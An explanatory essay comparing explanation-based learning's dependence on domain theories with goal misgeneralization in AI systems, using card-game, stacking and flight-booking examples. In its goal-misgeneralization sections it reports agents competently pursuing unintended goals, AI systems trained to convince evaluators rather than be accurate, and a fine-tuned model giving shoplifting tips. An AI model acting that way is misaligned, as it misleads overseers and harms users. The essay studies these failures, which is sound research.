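# What explanation-based learning teaches about goal misgeneralization from flawed background theories

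## What are explanation-based learning and goal misgeneralization?

Explanation-based learning (EBL) is a family of machine-learning methods, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, in which a program learns a general rule from a single example by working out why the example qualifies. The program starts with a domain theory, which is an explicit set of rules about its subject. It uses this theory to explain the example and keeps only the features used in the explanation. Goal misgeneralization is a newer term from AI safety research. It refers to a failure in which a trained system still acts skilfully in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, one that matched the intended goal only in training.

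An EBL system reasons with written rules, while the systems that misgeneralize their goals are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that training adjusts. Both kinds of system have to determine which features of a training situation matter, and both can get this wrong. When an EBL system made a mistake, researchers could follow its explanation back to the rules that might have caused it, though they usually could not narrow the cause to a single rule. A neural network's mistakes are much harder to trace. The two kinds of error may not be alike, but if they are, the older kind, which is easier to trace, might help explain the newer.

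### One play in a card game

*Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1989), a survey of the field, introduces the method with the card game Hearts. In the simplest version, four players hold thirteen cards each and play thirteen rounds, called tricks. In each trick, one player leads a card, and the others must play the same suit if they can. Whoever plays the highest card of that suit takes the trick and gets a penalty point for every heart in it.

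A student is learning the game by looking over a teacher's shoulder. On the fourth trick, the leader plays the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven. The student reasons that the trick contains hearts, so it is better to lose it, and that high cards tend to win later tricks, so it is better to get rid of a high card than a low one. The seven is the teacher's highest heart that is certain to lose to the eight.

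The student then discards the details this reasoning didn't use, such as the trick's number, the players' scores and the teacher's cards in other suits. This leaves the rule that when a trick contains hearts, a player should play the highest legal card that is sure to lose. The rule doesn't depend on the suit of the teacher's card. In Ellman's follow-up case, the lead suit is spades, the ten of spades and the queen of hearts are on the table, and the student holds the ace, eight and four of spades. Under the rule, the student plays the eight of spades, which has nothing obvious in common with the seven of hearts.

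Ellman calls this justified generalization, because the new rule follows from what the student already knew. The rule can therefore be wrong if that knowledge is wrong or incomplete. For example, many versions of Hearts reward a player who captures every heart. A student who knew only the simplest rules could watch a teacher play one of those versions, explain each card without a logical error, and still learn a rule that gives bad advice for some hands.

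### Many examples, or knowledge in advance

Most machine learning of the period instead used empirical learning, also called similarity-based learning, in which a program compares many examples of a concept and looks for what they have in common. After a single trick of Hearts, such a program couldn't tell which rule the teacher was following. "Play the highest card that will lose" fits what the teacher did, but so do "play a seven" and "play your second-highest heart". The program would need to see more tricks to rule out the wrong ones.

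In *Explanation-Based Generalization*, Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) described all generalization as a search through a vast space of possible definitions. Similarity-based methods narrow the search with data, while explanation-based methods use knowledge of the subject, which someone has to supply beforehand. Their procedure, explanation-based generalization (EBG), became the standard formal version of EBL. It produces each learned rule along with a proof that the rule follows from the domain theory. They saw this as the solution to the basic weakness of similarity-based methods, which cannot justify the generalizations they produce.

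The word "goal" means different things in EBG and in goal misgeneralization. In EBG, the "goal concept" is the concept the program is told to learn to recognize, such as "safe to stack". The program does not pursue it. In goal misgeneralization, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about.

Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so data alone cannot determine which rule a learner will choose. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. Ellman takes this definition from a 1980 paper by Mitchell, and adds that a learner with no bias could predict nothing beyond the examples it had seen. A bias can be as simple as a restricted vocabulary. A program with no word for "second-highest" cannot learn a rule about second-highest hearts. Another common bias is a preference for the most specific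 description that fits the examples.

Ellman counted the domain theory as a kind of bias, a "bias toward explainability". Mitchell and colleagues instead contrasted the two, saying that similarity-based methods rely on bias and explanation-based methods rely on knowledge. Ellman's reading seems better, because the domain theory does what the definition of bias describes when it picks one rule out of the many that fit a single example. The comparison with neural networks also depends on this reading, because a network has inductive biases but no domain theory in the literal sense.

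Ellman also pointed out that a bias in the form of a domain theory consists of statements about the world, so an expert can read it and object to it before the program has processed any examples. The expert can also change it without rebuilding the program. A restricted vocabulary contains no statements to judge true or false, and people usually evaluate it by seeing what the program learns. Much the same is true of a neural network's design.

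### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Explaining goal misgeneralization requires some terms from current machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system (usually called an agent) tries actions, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns more reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is its mapping from situations to actions. Language models go through pretraining, in which they learn patterns from very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then uses additional data to adapt the pretrained model to a task or a manner of behaving. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system meets in training and those it meets afterwards.

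*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One agent learned a video game in which the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. The paper defines goal misgeneralization for an agent trained on a reward $R$, the intended objective. It occurs when the agent still acts capably after a distribution shift but earns little of $R$ because it appears to optimize a different reward $R'$, its behavioural objective.

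"Acts capably" needs a test, or any failure at all would count as pursuit of some odd goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a stretch of behaviour $\tau$. On one, $\tau$ comes from an agent that pursues some reward function. On the other, it comes from a "device", a policy that optimizes nothing. The probability of the behaviour under the agent explanation is an average over candidate rewards, weighted by how plausible each one was to begin with:

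$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

A similar average over devices gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. If the agent explanation is more probable on average and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities only in a small grid world. For the video-game agents, they proposed a plausible behavioural objective, such as "move right", and ran further experiments to check it against a rival objective.

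*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, gives a second definition, intended to cover any learning system. It starts from two settings of a model's parameters that score equally well on the training data but behave differently in a new situation. The model misgeneralizes its goal if, in that situation, it has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. The paper provisionally counts a model as having a capability if a little tuning would bring it out. The definition does not require the model to desire anything or represent a goal internally.

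The definitions mostly agree, but they can differ when an agent heads purposefully for the wrong place because it has no way of finding the right one. This can count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues classify it as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for a comparison with EBL because it does not require reinforcement learning or a neural network.

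### Lost skills and wrong rewards

Shah and colleagues use one agent to show the difference between having a wrong goal and being incompetent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. In training, it learns to follow an expert partner that visits them correctly. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they instead replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent follows just as skilfully as before and is penalised repeatedly, even though it can observe its past rewards. It scores far worse than if it had stood still, which would have scored about zero, so a capable system with the wrong goal can be more dangerous than an incompetent one.

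The remedies differ as well. The 2022 paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what is rewarded. Improving the world model should help an agent that blunders, but it can make things worse if the reward model is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong end.

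The agent with the spheres had a correct reward throughout. In reward misspecification, by contrast, the reward itself is wrong, so a system can do exactly what its training favoured and still do something nobody wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make them more accurate. In goal misgeneralization, the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. A system can have both problems at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

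It can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed tips when asked about shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had mostly covered innocent questions, where "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answer. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the reward may have favoured the tips. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations. They also warn that they built many of their other examples to demonstrate the effect, so those examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

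### Two choices, many goals

Correct feedback can be consistent with more than one goal. The appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) shows this with an example that has no neural network and is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice from two of her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of three features: the cost, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2.

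| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list, Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| First list | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| First list | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Second list, Alice's choice | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second list | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second list | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights ranked Alice's choice first both times, because each list had only one non-stop flight and both sets weigh heavily against stops. Her choices therefore barely constrained the other two weights. Suppose Alice then has to choose between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop. Her own weights favour the cheap one, but the assistant, which can compare flights as well as before, books the expensive one.

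An EBL system in the assistant's place would have had a domain theory, and what it learned from the same two choices would have depended on the rules in that theory. A rule that people prefer to pay less, other things being equal, would have excluded the weights the assistant learned. A false rule, such as that people who fly at night do so because they like it, would have pushed the system towards the mistake the assistant made.

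A trained network faces the same problem as the assistant, but with far more features. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but to different behaviour outside it. This ambiguity explains how a system could end up with the wrong goal, but not which goal it will end up with. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore frames the problem as predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. According to Langosco and colleagues, the outcome depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm. In EBL, the corresponding bias was a readable list of rules.

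## How does an explanation decide which features of an example matter?

An EBL system keeps the features that its proof uses and discards the rest. The proof also determines how much each remaining feature may vary, and most of the work in EBG is finding these limits.

### A box on an end table

Mitchell and colleagues explained EBG with a program that learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. The program starts with four inputs:

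- The goal concept, with a definition. An object x is safe to stack on an object y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y.
- A training example. A red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 sits on a blue end table.
- The domain theory. An object's weight is its volume times its density. One object is lighter than another if it has the smaller weight. Every end table weighs 5.
- The operationality criterion. The learned rule may mention only features that appear in descriptions of examples, such as volume or colour, and a few other things that are easy to check, such as whether one number is less than another.

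The program still has something to learn, even though it already has a definition of the goal concept. The descriptions list volumes and densities, not which of two objects is lighter, so the program has to infer that before it can apply the definition.

The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the other object weighs 5 because it is an end table. The box is therefore lighter than the table and safe to stack on it, so the program doesn't need to check whether the table is fragile.

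This proof covers one box and one table. To turn it into a general rule, EBG uses goal regression, a technique from automated planning. It starts from the goal, stated for any x and y, and works back through the proof. At each step, it replaces a condition with the conditions that the rule used there requires.

| Rule that EBG works back through | What x and y must now satisfy |
|---|---|
| (start) | x is safe to stack on y |
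| Definition of the goal concept | x is lighter than y |
| Comparison of weights | x weighs $w_1$, y weighs $w_2$, and $w_1 < w_2$ |
| Weight is volume times density | x has volume $v$ and density $d$, y weighs $w_2$, and $v \times d < w_2$ |
| Every end table weighs 5 | x has volume $v$ and density $d$, y is an end table, and $v \times d < 5$ |

EBG stops there because the operationality criterion allows everything in the last line. The learned rule is:

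$$\text{Volume}(x,v)\wedge\text{Density}(x,d)\wedge(v\times d<5)\wedge\text{EndTable}(y)\;\rightarrow\;\text{SafeToStack}(x,y)$$

A crate with a volume of 8 and a density of 0.5 weighs 4, so under this rule it can go on any end table. At a density of 1 it would weigh 8, and the rule wouldn't apply. The stack could still be safe if the table isn't fragile.

The generalization keeps volume and density as features but drops their particular values. It also drops colour, and would drop a record of who owned the box, because no rule in the proof mentions either. x no longer has to be a box, while y still has to be an end table, only because the proof used a rule about end tables and none about boxes. The generalization also keeps the 5, which came from the theory, but not the 0.1, which came from the example.

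How often a feature appears does not affect whether it enters the learned rule. Even if every safe stack the program saw had a red box on top, redness would not be part of the rule. Langosco and colleagues' video-game agent had no such protection, and it learned to run to the end of the level because the coin was always there in training. But the EBL program is protected only by its theory. If that theory had a rule about red things, redness could enter the learned rule after a single example.

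### The same proof and no other

Goal regression finds the weakest conditions on x and y under which the same proof works. Another proof might need weaker or different conditions, but EBG doesn't look for one. *Explanation-Based Learning: An Alternative View* (DeJong and Mooney, 1986) gives the example of an ashtray of unknown density. If the theory also includes a standard weight of 1 for ashtrays, the full theory implies that the ashtray is safe to stack on an end table. The learned rule can't reach this conclusion because it requires the weight to be calculated from volume and density, as in the original proof.

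DeJong and Mooney also found that the published procedure left out a step, which could make a rule too broad even when the theory was true. Their example theory has four rules: a person who hates someone and has a weapon kills that person, a depressed person hates himself, a person who buys something has it, and a gun is a weapon. John is depressed and has bought a gun, so the theory implies that he will kill himself. When EBG works back from the goal "x kills y", it produces the conditions that y is depressed and that y has bought a gun. These conditions don't mention x, so if the conclusion is still "x kills y", the rule implies that everyone kills every depressed person who buys a gun.

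The proof works only when x and y are the same person, and the conclusion has to include that restriction. One remedy, which Mitchell's group had described elsewhere, is to rerun the proof from the generalized conditions and see what conclusion follows. DeJong and Mooney's program instead keeps two lists of substitutions, SPECIFIC and GENERAL, as it builds its proof. Substitutions from matching a rule to a fact about the example go only on SPECIFIC, while those from matching one rule to another go on both lists. Applying GENERAL to the finished proof gives both the right conditions and the right conclusion. In the stacking example, "volume is 1" would be only on SPECIFIC, while "the table's weight is 5" would be on both.

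### What the proof guarantees

With that correction, the learned rule $R$ follows logically from the domain theory $T$ (which here includes the definition of the goal concept), so $R$ is true if everything in $T$ is true. If $R$ gives a wrong answer, at least one of the rules in its proof is false, and $T$ would have given the same wrong answer without any learning. For instance, if some fragile end tables weigh only 2, both $T$ and $R$ will wrongly imply that a box weighing 3 is safe to stack on them.

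The example doesn't strengthen this guarantee. EBG doesn't count the box's presence on the table as evidence that end tables weigh 5, so even a thousand successful explanations wouldn't change how credible $T$ is.

What the example does is select one consequence of the theory for the program to store. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, gives the stacking program a different pair of objects. The upper one has a volume of 3 and a density of 2, and the lower one has a volume of 5 and a density of 4. From these the program might derive this rule:

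$$\text{volume}(x)\times\text{density}(x)<\text{volume}(y)\times\text{density}(y)\;\rightarrow\;\text{SafeToStack}(x,y)$$

This rule doesn't mention end tables or the number 5, so a mistake about the weight of end tables couldn't affect it. The same theory implied both rules before the program processed either example.

A program could also find such rules without an example, by working out consequences of its theory in advance. Dietterich's review of the field, *Machine Learning*, explains why an example is still useful. It describes LEAP, a program that learned chip design rules by watching an expert. When the expert built a clever circuit from three NOR gates, LEAP used its knowledge of Boolean logic to prove that the design was correct, and then generalized the proof. That knowledge already implied that the design would work, but it also implied a vast number of other things, and the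 expert's choice pointed to one that was likely to come up in practice.

### Does the program learn anything?

Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, argued that in one important sense programs like these learn nothing. He started from an idea of the AI researcher Allen Newell, who proposed describing a program at the "knowledge level", by its goals and what it knows, ignoring how it stores or computes anything. At this level, a program counts as knowing every logical consequence of the facts it holds, however long it would take to derive them. The set of all these consequences is the deductive closure of the facts, written $\mathrm{Cn}(T)$. Storing a rule that the theory already implies leaves this set unchanged:

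$$T\models R\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cn}(T\cup\{R\})=\mathrm{Cn}(T)$$

Dietterich's main example was LEX, which learned when to apply each standard integration method. Even before practice, it could solve any integral those methods could solve, given enough time to try them in every order, so practice only made it faster. The same was true of its successor, LEX2, which deduced when each method applied, much as EBG does. Dietterich called this kind of speedup symbol-level learning. For knowledge-level learning, a program must afterward be able to infer everything it could before and at least one thing more.

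Dietterich admitted that this definition has odd results. It implies that anyone who learns the rules of chess "knows" how to play perfectly, so grand masters gain no knowledge from years of study. He suggested treating the grand master as two systems, one that holds the rules and another that holds a growing store of recognizable positions. The second system does learn at the knowledge level.

Doyle (1988), in *On Rationality and Learning*, judged learning by its usefulness instead. He pointed out that an encrypted message, together with number theory and knowledge of the coding method and the language, can logically imply the original text. Deriving the text that way takes too much computation, so someone who discovers the key has still learned something. Most logical consequences are not useful in this way, and storing them only clutters memory. Doyle's account fits the ordinary meaning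 of "learn" better, but Dietterich's distinction is more useful for deciding how far to trust a learned rule, because it separates rules that can contain new errors from rules that can only repeat old ones.

Even the gain in speed isn't certain. A larger collection of rules takes longer to search, and Dietterich reports that Prodigy, a problem-solving program that used EBL, became slower as it learned until its designer added a step to simplify the new rules.

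Programs that compare many examples do go beyond their initial knowledge. For instance, AQ11 might be given a small red square and a big black circle that are labeled "pretty" and a small black circle that isn't, and conclude that all big or red objects are pretty. The three examples don't imply this. Dietterich noticed that the conclusion would follow if AQ11 had started with the assumption that either everything big or red is pretty, or everything big or black is, because the small black circle rules out the second possibility. But AQ11 had also learned to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples, and by the same reasoning it must have started with knowledge about soybeans, which Dietterich called absurd.

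### When one example does add knowledge

The idea is much less absurd for a program with an explicit domain theory, because someone can write the necessary belief into the theory. The belief has to be weak enough that the theory doesn't already imply the general rule, but strong enough that the theory and one example together imply it. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) identified a form of belief that meets both conditions, called a determination. A determination specifies that one set of features fixes the value of another, but not what that value is.

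The stacking program can show how this works. Take away the rule that every end table weighs 5 and put in its place the statement that an object's type determines its weight:

$$\forall y\,\forall z\;\bigl[\text{type}(y)=\text{type}(z)\rightarrow\text{weight}(y)=\text{weight}(z)\bigr]$$

The theory no longer implies any particular weight for end tables. If the program then observes one end table that weighs 5, it can deduce that all end tables weigh 5. The original theory did not imply this conclusion, which follows deductively once the example is added.

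Ellman defines justified generalization broadly enough to cover this case, because he requires the learned concept to follow from the background knowledge and the training examples together. In the original stacking problem, the background knowledge was enough by itself, so the example was redundant. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) treats this redundancy as a problem to avoid, and shows that prior knowledge in the form of determinations justifies the inference while still requiring the example. It also proposes a statistical version, called uniformity, for cases where the connection is not exact.

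Determinations are consistent with Dietterich's point about EBG. His classification already included programs that gain knowledge by combining new facts with old rules, such as a database that contains "all men are mortal" and then receives the fact that Homer is a man. Determinations show that generalizing from one example can belong in that class, provided the example contains a fact that the theory couldn't supply.

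Determinations can also be false. The one in this example is false because shops sell both heavy and light end tables. A program that relied on it would weigh one table and draw a false conclusion about all the others, even though every step of its reasoning was valid.

Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) replied to Dietterich differently. They observed that EBL can work over many kinds of domain theory, and they used it in Soar, a general problem-solving program, for rote memorization and for induction from several examples. They presented the induction as knowledge-level learning that deduction from prior knowledge can't account for. A rule learned by such induction lacks the guarantee that EBG provides, because the reasoning behind it includes a guess.

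### A kidnapping and a telephone

DeJong and Mooney had a more practical complaint, that EBG kept too many features. Their own program learned from stories. In one, John points a gun at Mary, who is wearing blue jeans, and makes her get into his car. He locks her in his hotel room, telephones her father Fred, a millionaire, and releases her after Fred pays him $250,000 at a restaurant.

EBG would drop the jeans, which play no part in explaining how John got the money. But the telephone call is part of the explanation, because Fred wouldn't have paid without knowing the terms. So EBG would learn a rule that covers only kidnappings that involve a telephone. According to DeJong and Mooney, the rule would also require the victim to be a millionaire's daughter and the payment to take place at a restaurant.

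They proposed to generalize the explanation before extracting a rule from it. Their program had a library of schemata, which are general patterns of action such as capturing someone, bargaining or communicating. If part of the story is a routine case of a known schema, the program keeps the schema and drops the details, so it keeps "capture" but not the gun or the car. It also removes any fact that matters only because it implies a more abstract one. It replaces the telephone call with communication, and Fred's being Mary's father with a close personal relationship. The resulting concept would also cover a kidnapper who sent a ransom note to the victim's wife.

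On this account, a feature can matter even when its particular form doesn't, and the program's existing concepts determine which form it keeps. DeJong and Mooney therefore objected to a fixed operationality criterion, because how hard a feature is to check depends on the case. In their example, the predicate "provable" is easy to check for "2 + 2 = 4" but was very hard to check for Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved in 1986. They preferred to count a goal as operational when the program has a schema for achieving it. The set of operational goals then grows as the program learns, so an example can yield a more abstract rule later than it would have earlier.

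DeJong and Mooney also wanted their method to consider where an explanation comes from. A program that explains an expert's actions needs less search than one that has to invent a solution, but it may copy the expert's inefficiencies. In one of their examples, a robot watches someone assemble a miniature bench with three slow straight-line movements and a rotation. EBG would preserve the whole sequence. Their method checks whether the program already has a better way to achieve each part, and replaces the first two movements and the rotation with a single faster movement.

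### True theories that teach different rules

Schemata are one case of a more general effect. Two true theories that agree about every stack of furniture can still lead to different learned rules because they are written differently.

In the stacking example, the program treated "volume times density" as a general operation, so the rule covers any pair of numbers whose product is below 5. If the theory had instead listed products as separate facts, such as 1 times 0.1 is 0.1, and the generalized proof had kept that fact, the rule would cover only objects with a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1.

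Dietterich describes the same effect in a program that solves simple equations. If the program's theory has a general rule for dividing both sides of an equation by a number, EBL turns one solved problem into a rule for a whole family of problems, but if the theory has a separate division rule for each pair of numbers, EBL only stores individual answers. The order of the steps also matters. If the program leaves its arithmetic until the end, it can cut those steps from the proof and keep a general rule, but doing the arithmetic earlier builds the particular numbers into every step that follows.

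The number of steps in an example can also become part of the rule. In Dietterich's example, a robot passes through four rooms on its way to a fifth. The rule EBL extracts applies only when exactly four rooms lie between the robot and its destination, because the proof contains one step for each door. Nothing in the theory is false, and the robot may have no trouble with a longer route if it plans from scratch.

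A program can reduce this dependence by explaining several examples and keeping only the largest part that their proofs share. For equations, this can remove the details of how the program checked that an expression was a constant. The resulting rule covers more cases, but the program has to do that check each time it uses the rule.

The operationality criterion can't determine the right level of detail either. Doyle imagines a program that learns to recognize a cup from an image. Its definition might consist of millions of conditions on individual points of a retina. Each condition would satisfy the criterion because it is trivial to check, but the definition as a whole would be useless.

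## What goes wrong when the domain theory is incomplete or false?

A rule learned by EBG is only as reliable as the domain theory behind it, and domain theories are hard to get right. Rajamoney and DeJong (1987) explained in *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* that the expert who writes the theory has to foresee every task and situation in which the program will use it, which is virtually impossible in a complex domain. Danyluk (1989), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods*, agreed that complex real-world domains rarely have a theory that is complete, correct and quick to reason with.

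### Kinds of fault

Mitchell and colleagues briefly described three kinds of faulty theory. If a theory is incomplete, the program can't finish a proof because the theory lacks relevant information. If it is inconsistent, the program can derive contradictory statements. If it is intractable, the proof would take more computation than is available.

Rajamoney and DeJong objected that these categories overlap. For instance, an expert may leave out details to make a theory tractable, and a contradiction can come from a missing rule as well as from a false one. They split incompleteness and inconsistency into two kinds each, and listed the problems each fault causes when a program tries to explain an example.

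| What happens when the program tries to explain an example | Fault in the theory |
|---|---|
| It can't complete the proof | A rule or fact is missing |
| It finds several explanations when only one can be true | The theory lacks the detail needed to choose between them |
| It has too many possible paths to search | The theory lacks the knowledge needed to choose a path |
| It proves two conclusions that contradict each other | A rule or fact is false, or a missing rule would have blocked one of the proofs |
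| It runs out of time on a proof with a great many small steps | The theory is intractable |

In this scheme, a false rule is detected only through a contradiction, either between two proofs or between a prediction and what the program observes. Rajamoney and DeJong's system doesn't revise its theory until it detects a problem, but a false rule may cause no problem during learning. Suppose the end table in the stacking example really weighs 3, while the theory puts every end table at 5. The box weighs 0.1, so the program still correctly proves that the box is safe to stack on the table. The mistake matters only later, when someone applies the learned rule to a box that weighs 4, which is heavier than the table. The video-game agent that ran past the coin also showed no fault until the researchers moved the coin.

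Ellman criticized both classifications for not separating incomplete theories from incorrect ones, and proposed four tests instead:

- Completeness. For every example, the theory implies at least one answer to whether the example belongs to the concept.
- Consistency. For every example, the theory implies at most one answer.
- Correctness. Every answer that the theory implies is true.
- Tractability. The program can explain every example within set limits of time and memory.

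A theory $T$ is complete for a concept $C$ if every example $e$ satisfies $T\models C(e)$ or $T\models\neg C(e)$, and consistent if no example satisfies both. Neither property requires the theory to match the world. A theory that classified every stack of furniture as safe would be complete, consistent and very fast, but wrong about every unsafe stack.

### Missing rules and missing conditions

Ellman considered an incorrect theory a worse problem than an incomplete one. If a theory is true but has gaps, the program may fail to explain some examples, but any explanation it finds is correct. It can then generalize from that explanation as if the theory were complete. An incorrect theory can produce an explanation that omits a key detail, and then the learned rule omits it too.

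Some invented changes to the stacking theory illustrate the difference. First, if we delete the rule that every end table weighs 5, the program can still calculate that the box weighs 0.1, but it has no table weight to compare this with. It also can't finish the proof by showing that the table isn't fragile, because the theory has no rules about fragility. So the program finds no explanation and learns nothing from the example, but it doesn't store a false rule either.

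Suppose the theory has that rule again, but safe stacking also requires a flat top, which the theory never mentions. Even if the description of the example records that the table's top is flat, EBG will discard this fact along with the table's colour, because the proof uses neither. The program learns the same rule as before, which allows a box weighing 4 to go on an end table with a sloping top. A hundred more examples with flat tables wouldn't help, because the program would discard that fact every time.

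A program that learns by comparing examples might have kept the flat top in the stacking example, because it keeps every feature that the examples share. But this method can also keep coincidental features. Danyluk describes a program that learns what a cup is from two cups and one other object. Both cups are ceramic and have a flat bottom, a concavity and a handle, while the other object has no handle. The program wrongly makes "ceramic" part of the definition because both cups share it. EBL avoids such coincidences by ignoring whatever its theory doesn't use, but this also makes it ignore necessary conditions that the theory leaves out.

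People make this kind of mistake too. In *Acquiring Domain Knowledge for Planning by Experimentation*, Gil (1992) imagines someone whose plan for drying their hair is to get the hair dryer, plug it in, turn it on and use it. One day the dryer doesn't start because the bathroom light switch also controls the outlet, and the light is off. The light had been on every other time, so nothing in the person's experience had shown that the plan was missing a condition about it.

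Even after the failure, the cause isn't obvious. In Gil's example, the dryer could be broken, the plug could be loose, or the dryer might work only when the window is closed. The person has used the dryer on different days of the week, so the day probably doesn't matter. But they have never used it with the light off, so past experience can't rule that out as the cause.

Gil counts missing conditions as incomplete knowledge. By Ellman's tests, though, a rule that a plugged-in dryer starts whenever someone turns it on is incorrect, because it makes a false prediction. The label matters because "incomplete" can make a fault sound harmless. A missing rule usually just leaves a question unanswered, but a condition missing from a rule can lead to a wrong answer, which EBL can turn into a new rule. Ellman's reassurance about incomplete theories applies only to missing rules.

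### Rules that are too narrow

A false theory doesn't always make a learned rule too broad. The stacking rule allows any box that weighs less than 5 on an end table. Suppose that the table is fragile and really weighs $w$, so that a box of weight $b$ is safe only if $b<w$. The rule then makes two kinds of mistake:

$$w\le b<5\quad\text{(it allows an unsafe box)}\qquad\qquad 5\le b<w\quad\text{(it misses a safe box)}$$

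For instance, if the table weighs 9, the rule doesn't cover a box that weighs 7, although the stack would be safe. Both mistakes come from the same false statement about end tables.

Pazzani (1989), in *Detecting and Correcting Errors of Omission After Explanation-Based Learning*, studied cases where a learned rule fails to apply when it should. The method traces such an error to one of the inference rules in the domain theory. These errors are mostly an inconvenience in stacking, but they could be the more dangerous kind of error in a program that watches for gas leaks.

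### When a gap becomes an error

Ellman also described a situation in which a missing rule does lead to false conclusions. It arises in nonmonotonic reasoning, where adding a statement to a theory can remove a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Many everyday rules have exceptions, and learning about an exception can overturn a conclusion that seemed to follow.

"Every end table weighs 5" is more believable as a default, a rule that holds unless something is known to be unusual about the table:

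$$\text{EndTable}(y)\wedge\text{not Exception}(y)\rightarrow\text{Weight}(y,5)$$

In this rule, "not" means the program can't prove $y$ is an exception. Suppose wicker end tables weigh 2, but the program has no rule saying they are exceptions. It will conclude that a wicker table weighs 5, and it may then learn that a box weighing 4 can sit on one. Adding that rule would remove the conclusion about the table's weight, so the missing rule has caused the same kind of error as a false rule would.

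Rajamoney and DeJong give a related warning about the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats anything it can't prove as false. In the stacking theory, an object is safe to stack on if it isn't fragile, but the theory has no rules for deciding what is fragile. A program that makes the closed-world assumption and has no other information about a glass cabinet would conclude that the cabinet isn't fragile, and then "prove" that an anvil is safe to stack on top. If it couldn't prove that the cabinet is fragile, a more cautious program would treat the question as open.

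New information can also directly contradict the theory. Suppose the program weighs a fragile end table and gets 3. If the theory has a strict rule that all end tables weigh 5, the program can now prove that a box weighing 4 is both lighter and heavier than the table. If 5 is only a default that a measured weight overrides, the program can use the measurement.

The contradiction is useful if the program detects it, because it shows that something is wrong, though not what. The rule about end tables may be false, the scale may be inaccurate, or someone may have mislabelled a stool as an end table. If the program accepts the first proof it finds, it may never detect the contradiction. It will then learn a rule from whichever weight it tried first.

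### Theories that explain too much

Sometimes a theory offers several explanations for a true observation. In Rajamoney and DeJong's example, a program observes someone heating a mixture of alcohol and water. An unknown liquid starts to collect in a second, colder container. According to the program's theory, boiling produces vapour, which raises the pressure, flows into the second container and condenses there. The theory doesn't include whether alcohol or water boils first.

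The program therefore finds three explanations. In one, the alcohol boils first and collects in the second container, in another the water does, and in the third they boil together and the mixture collects. Only the alcohol explanation describes a useful way to separate alcohol from water. A program that generalized the water explanation would learn a procedure that delivers the wrong liquid. Rajamoney and DeJong suggested that the program should test the liquid, or find out which has the lower boiling point, before it learns anything.

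Rajamoney and DeJong called this theory incomplete because it lacks a necessary detail, while Danyluk treated the same kind of fault as incorrectness. "Incomplete" fits better because the theory contains no false statement about boiling points. The program introduces a falsehood if it assumes an answer to finish one of the proofs and then treats that assumption as established.

Ellman describes an even more permissive kind, called a promiscuous theory, which can generate a plausible explanation of nearly anything. In one example, a liberal senator from Connecticut votes on a defence-spending bill. The theory predicts a no vote because he is a liberal and a yes vote because his state has a large defence industry. If he votes yes, an EBL program could learn that senators from states with large defence industries support such bills. If he votes no, it could learn that liberals oppose them.

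Finding an explanation normally shows at least that the theory agrees with the example. But the program would have found an explanation for the senator's vote whichever way he voted, so finding one is no evidence that it found the real reason.

A contradictory theory can do even more harm if the program uses proof by contradiction, in which it assumes a statement is false and looks for a contradiction. If the theory of senators implies that the same senator both will and won't vote yes, it already contains a contradiction, and the program could use it to "prove" anything, including that the anvil is safe on the glass cabinet. A program that only chains if-then rules together avoids this problem, but it can still learn both of the conflicting rules about senators.

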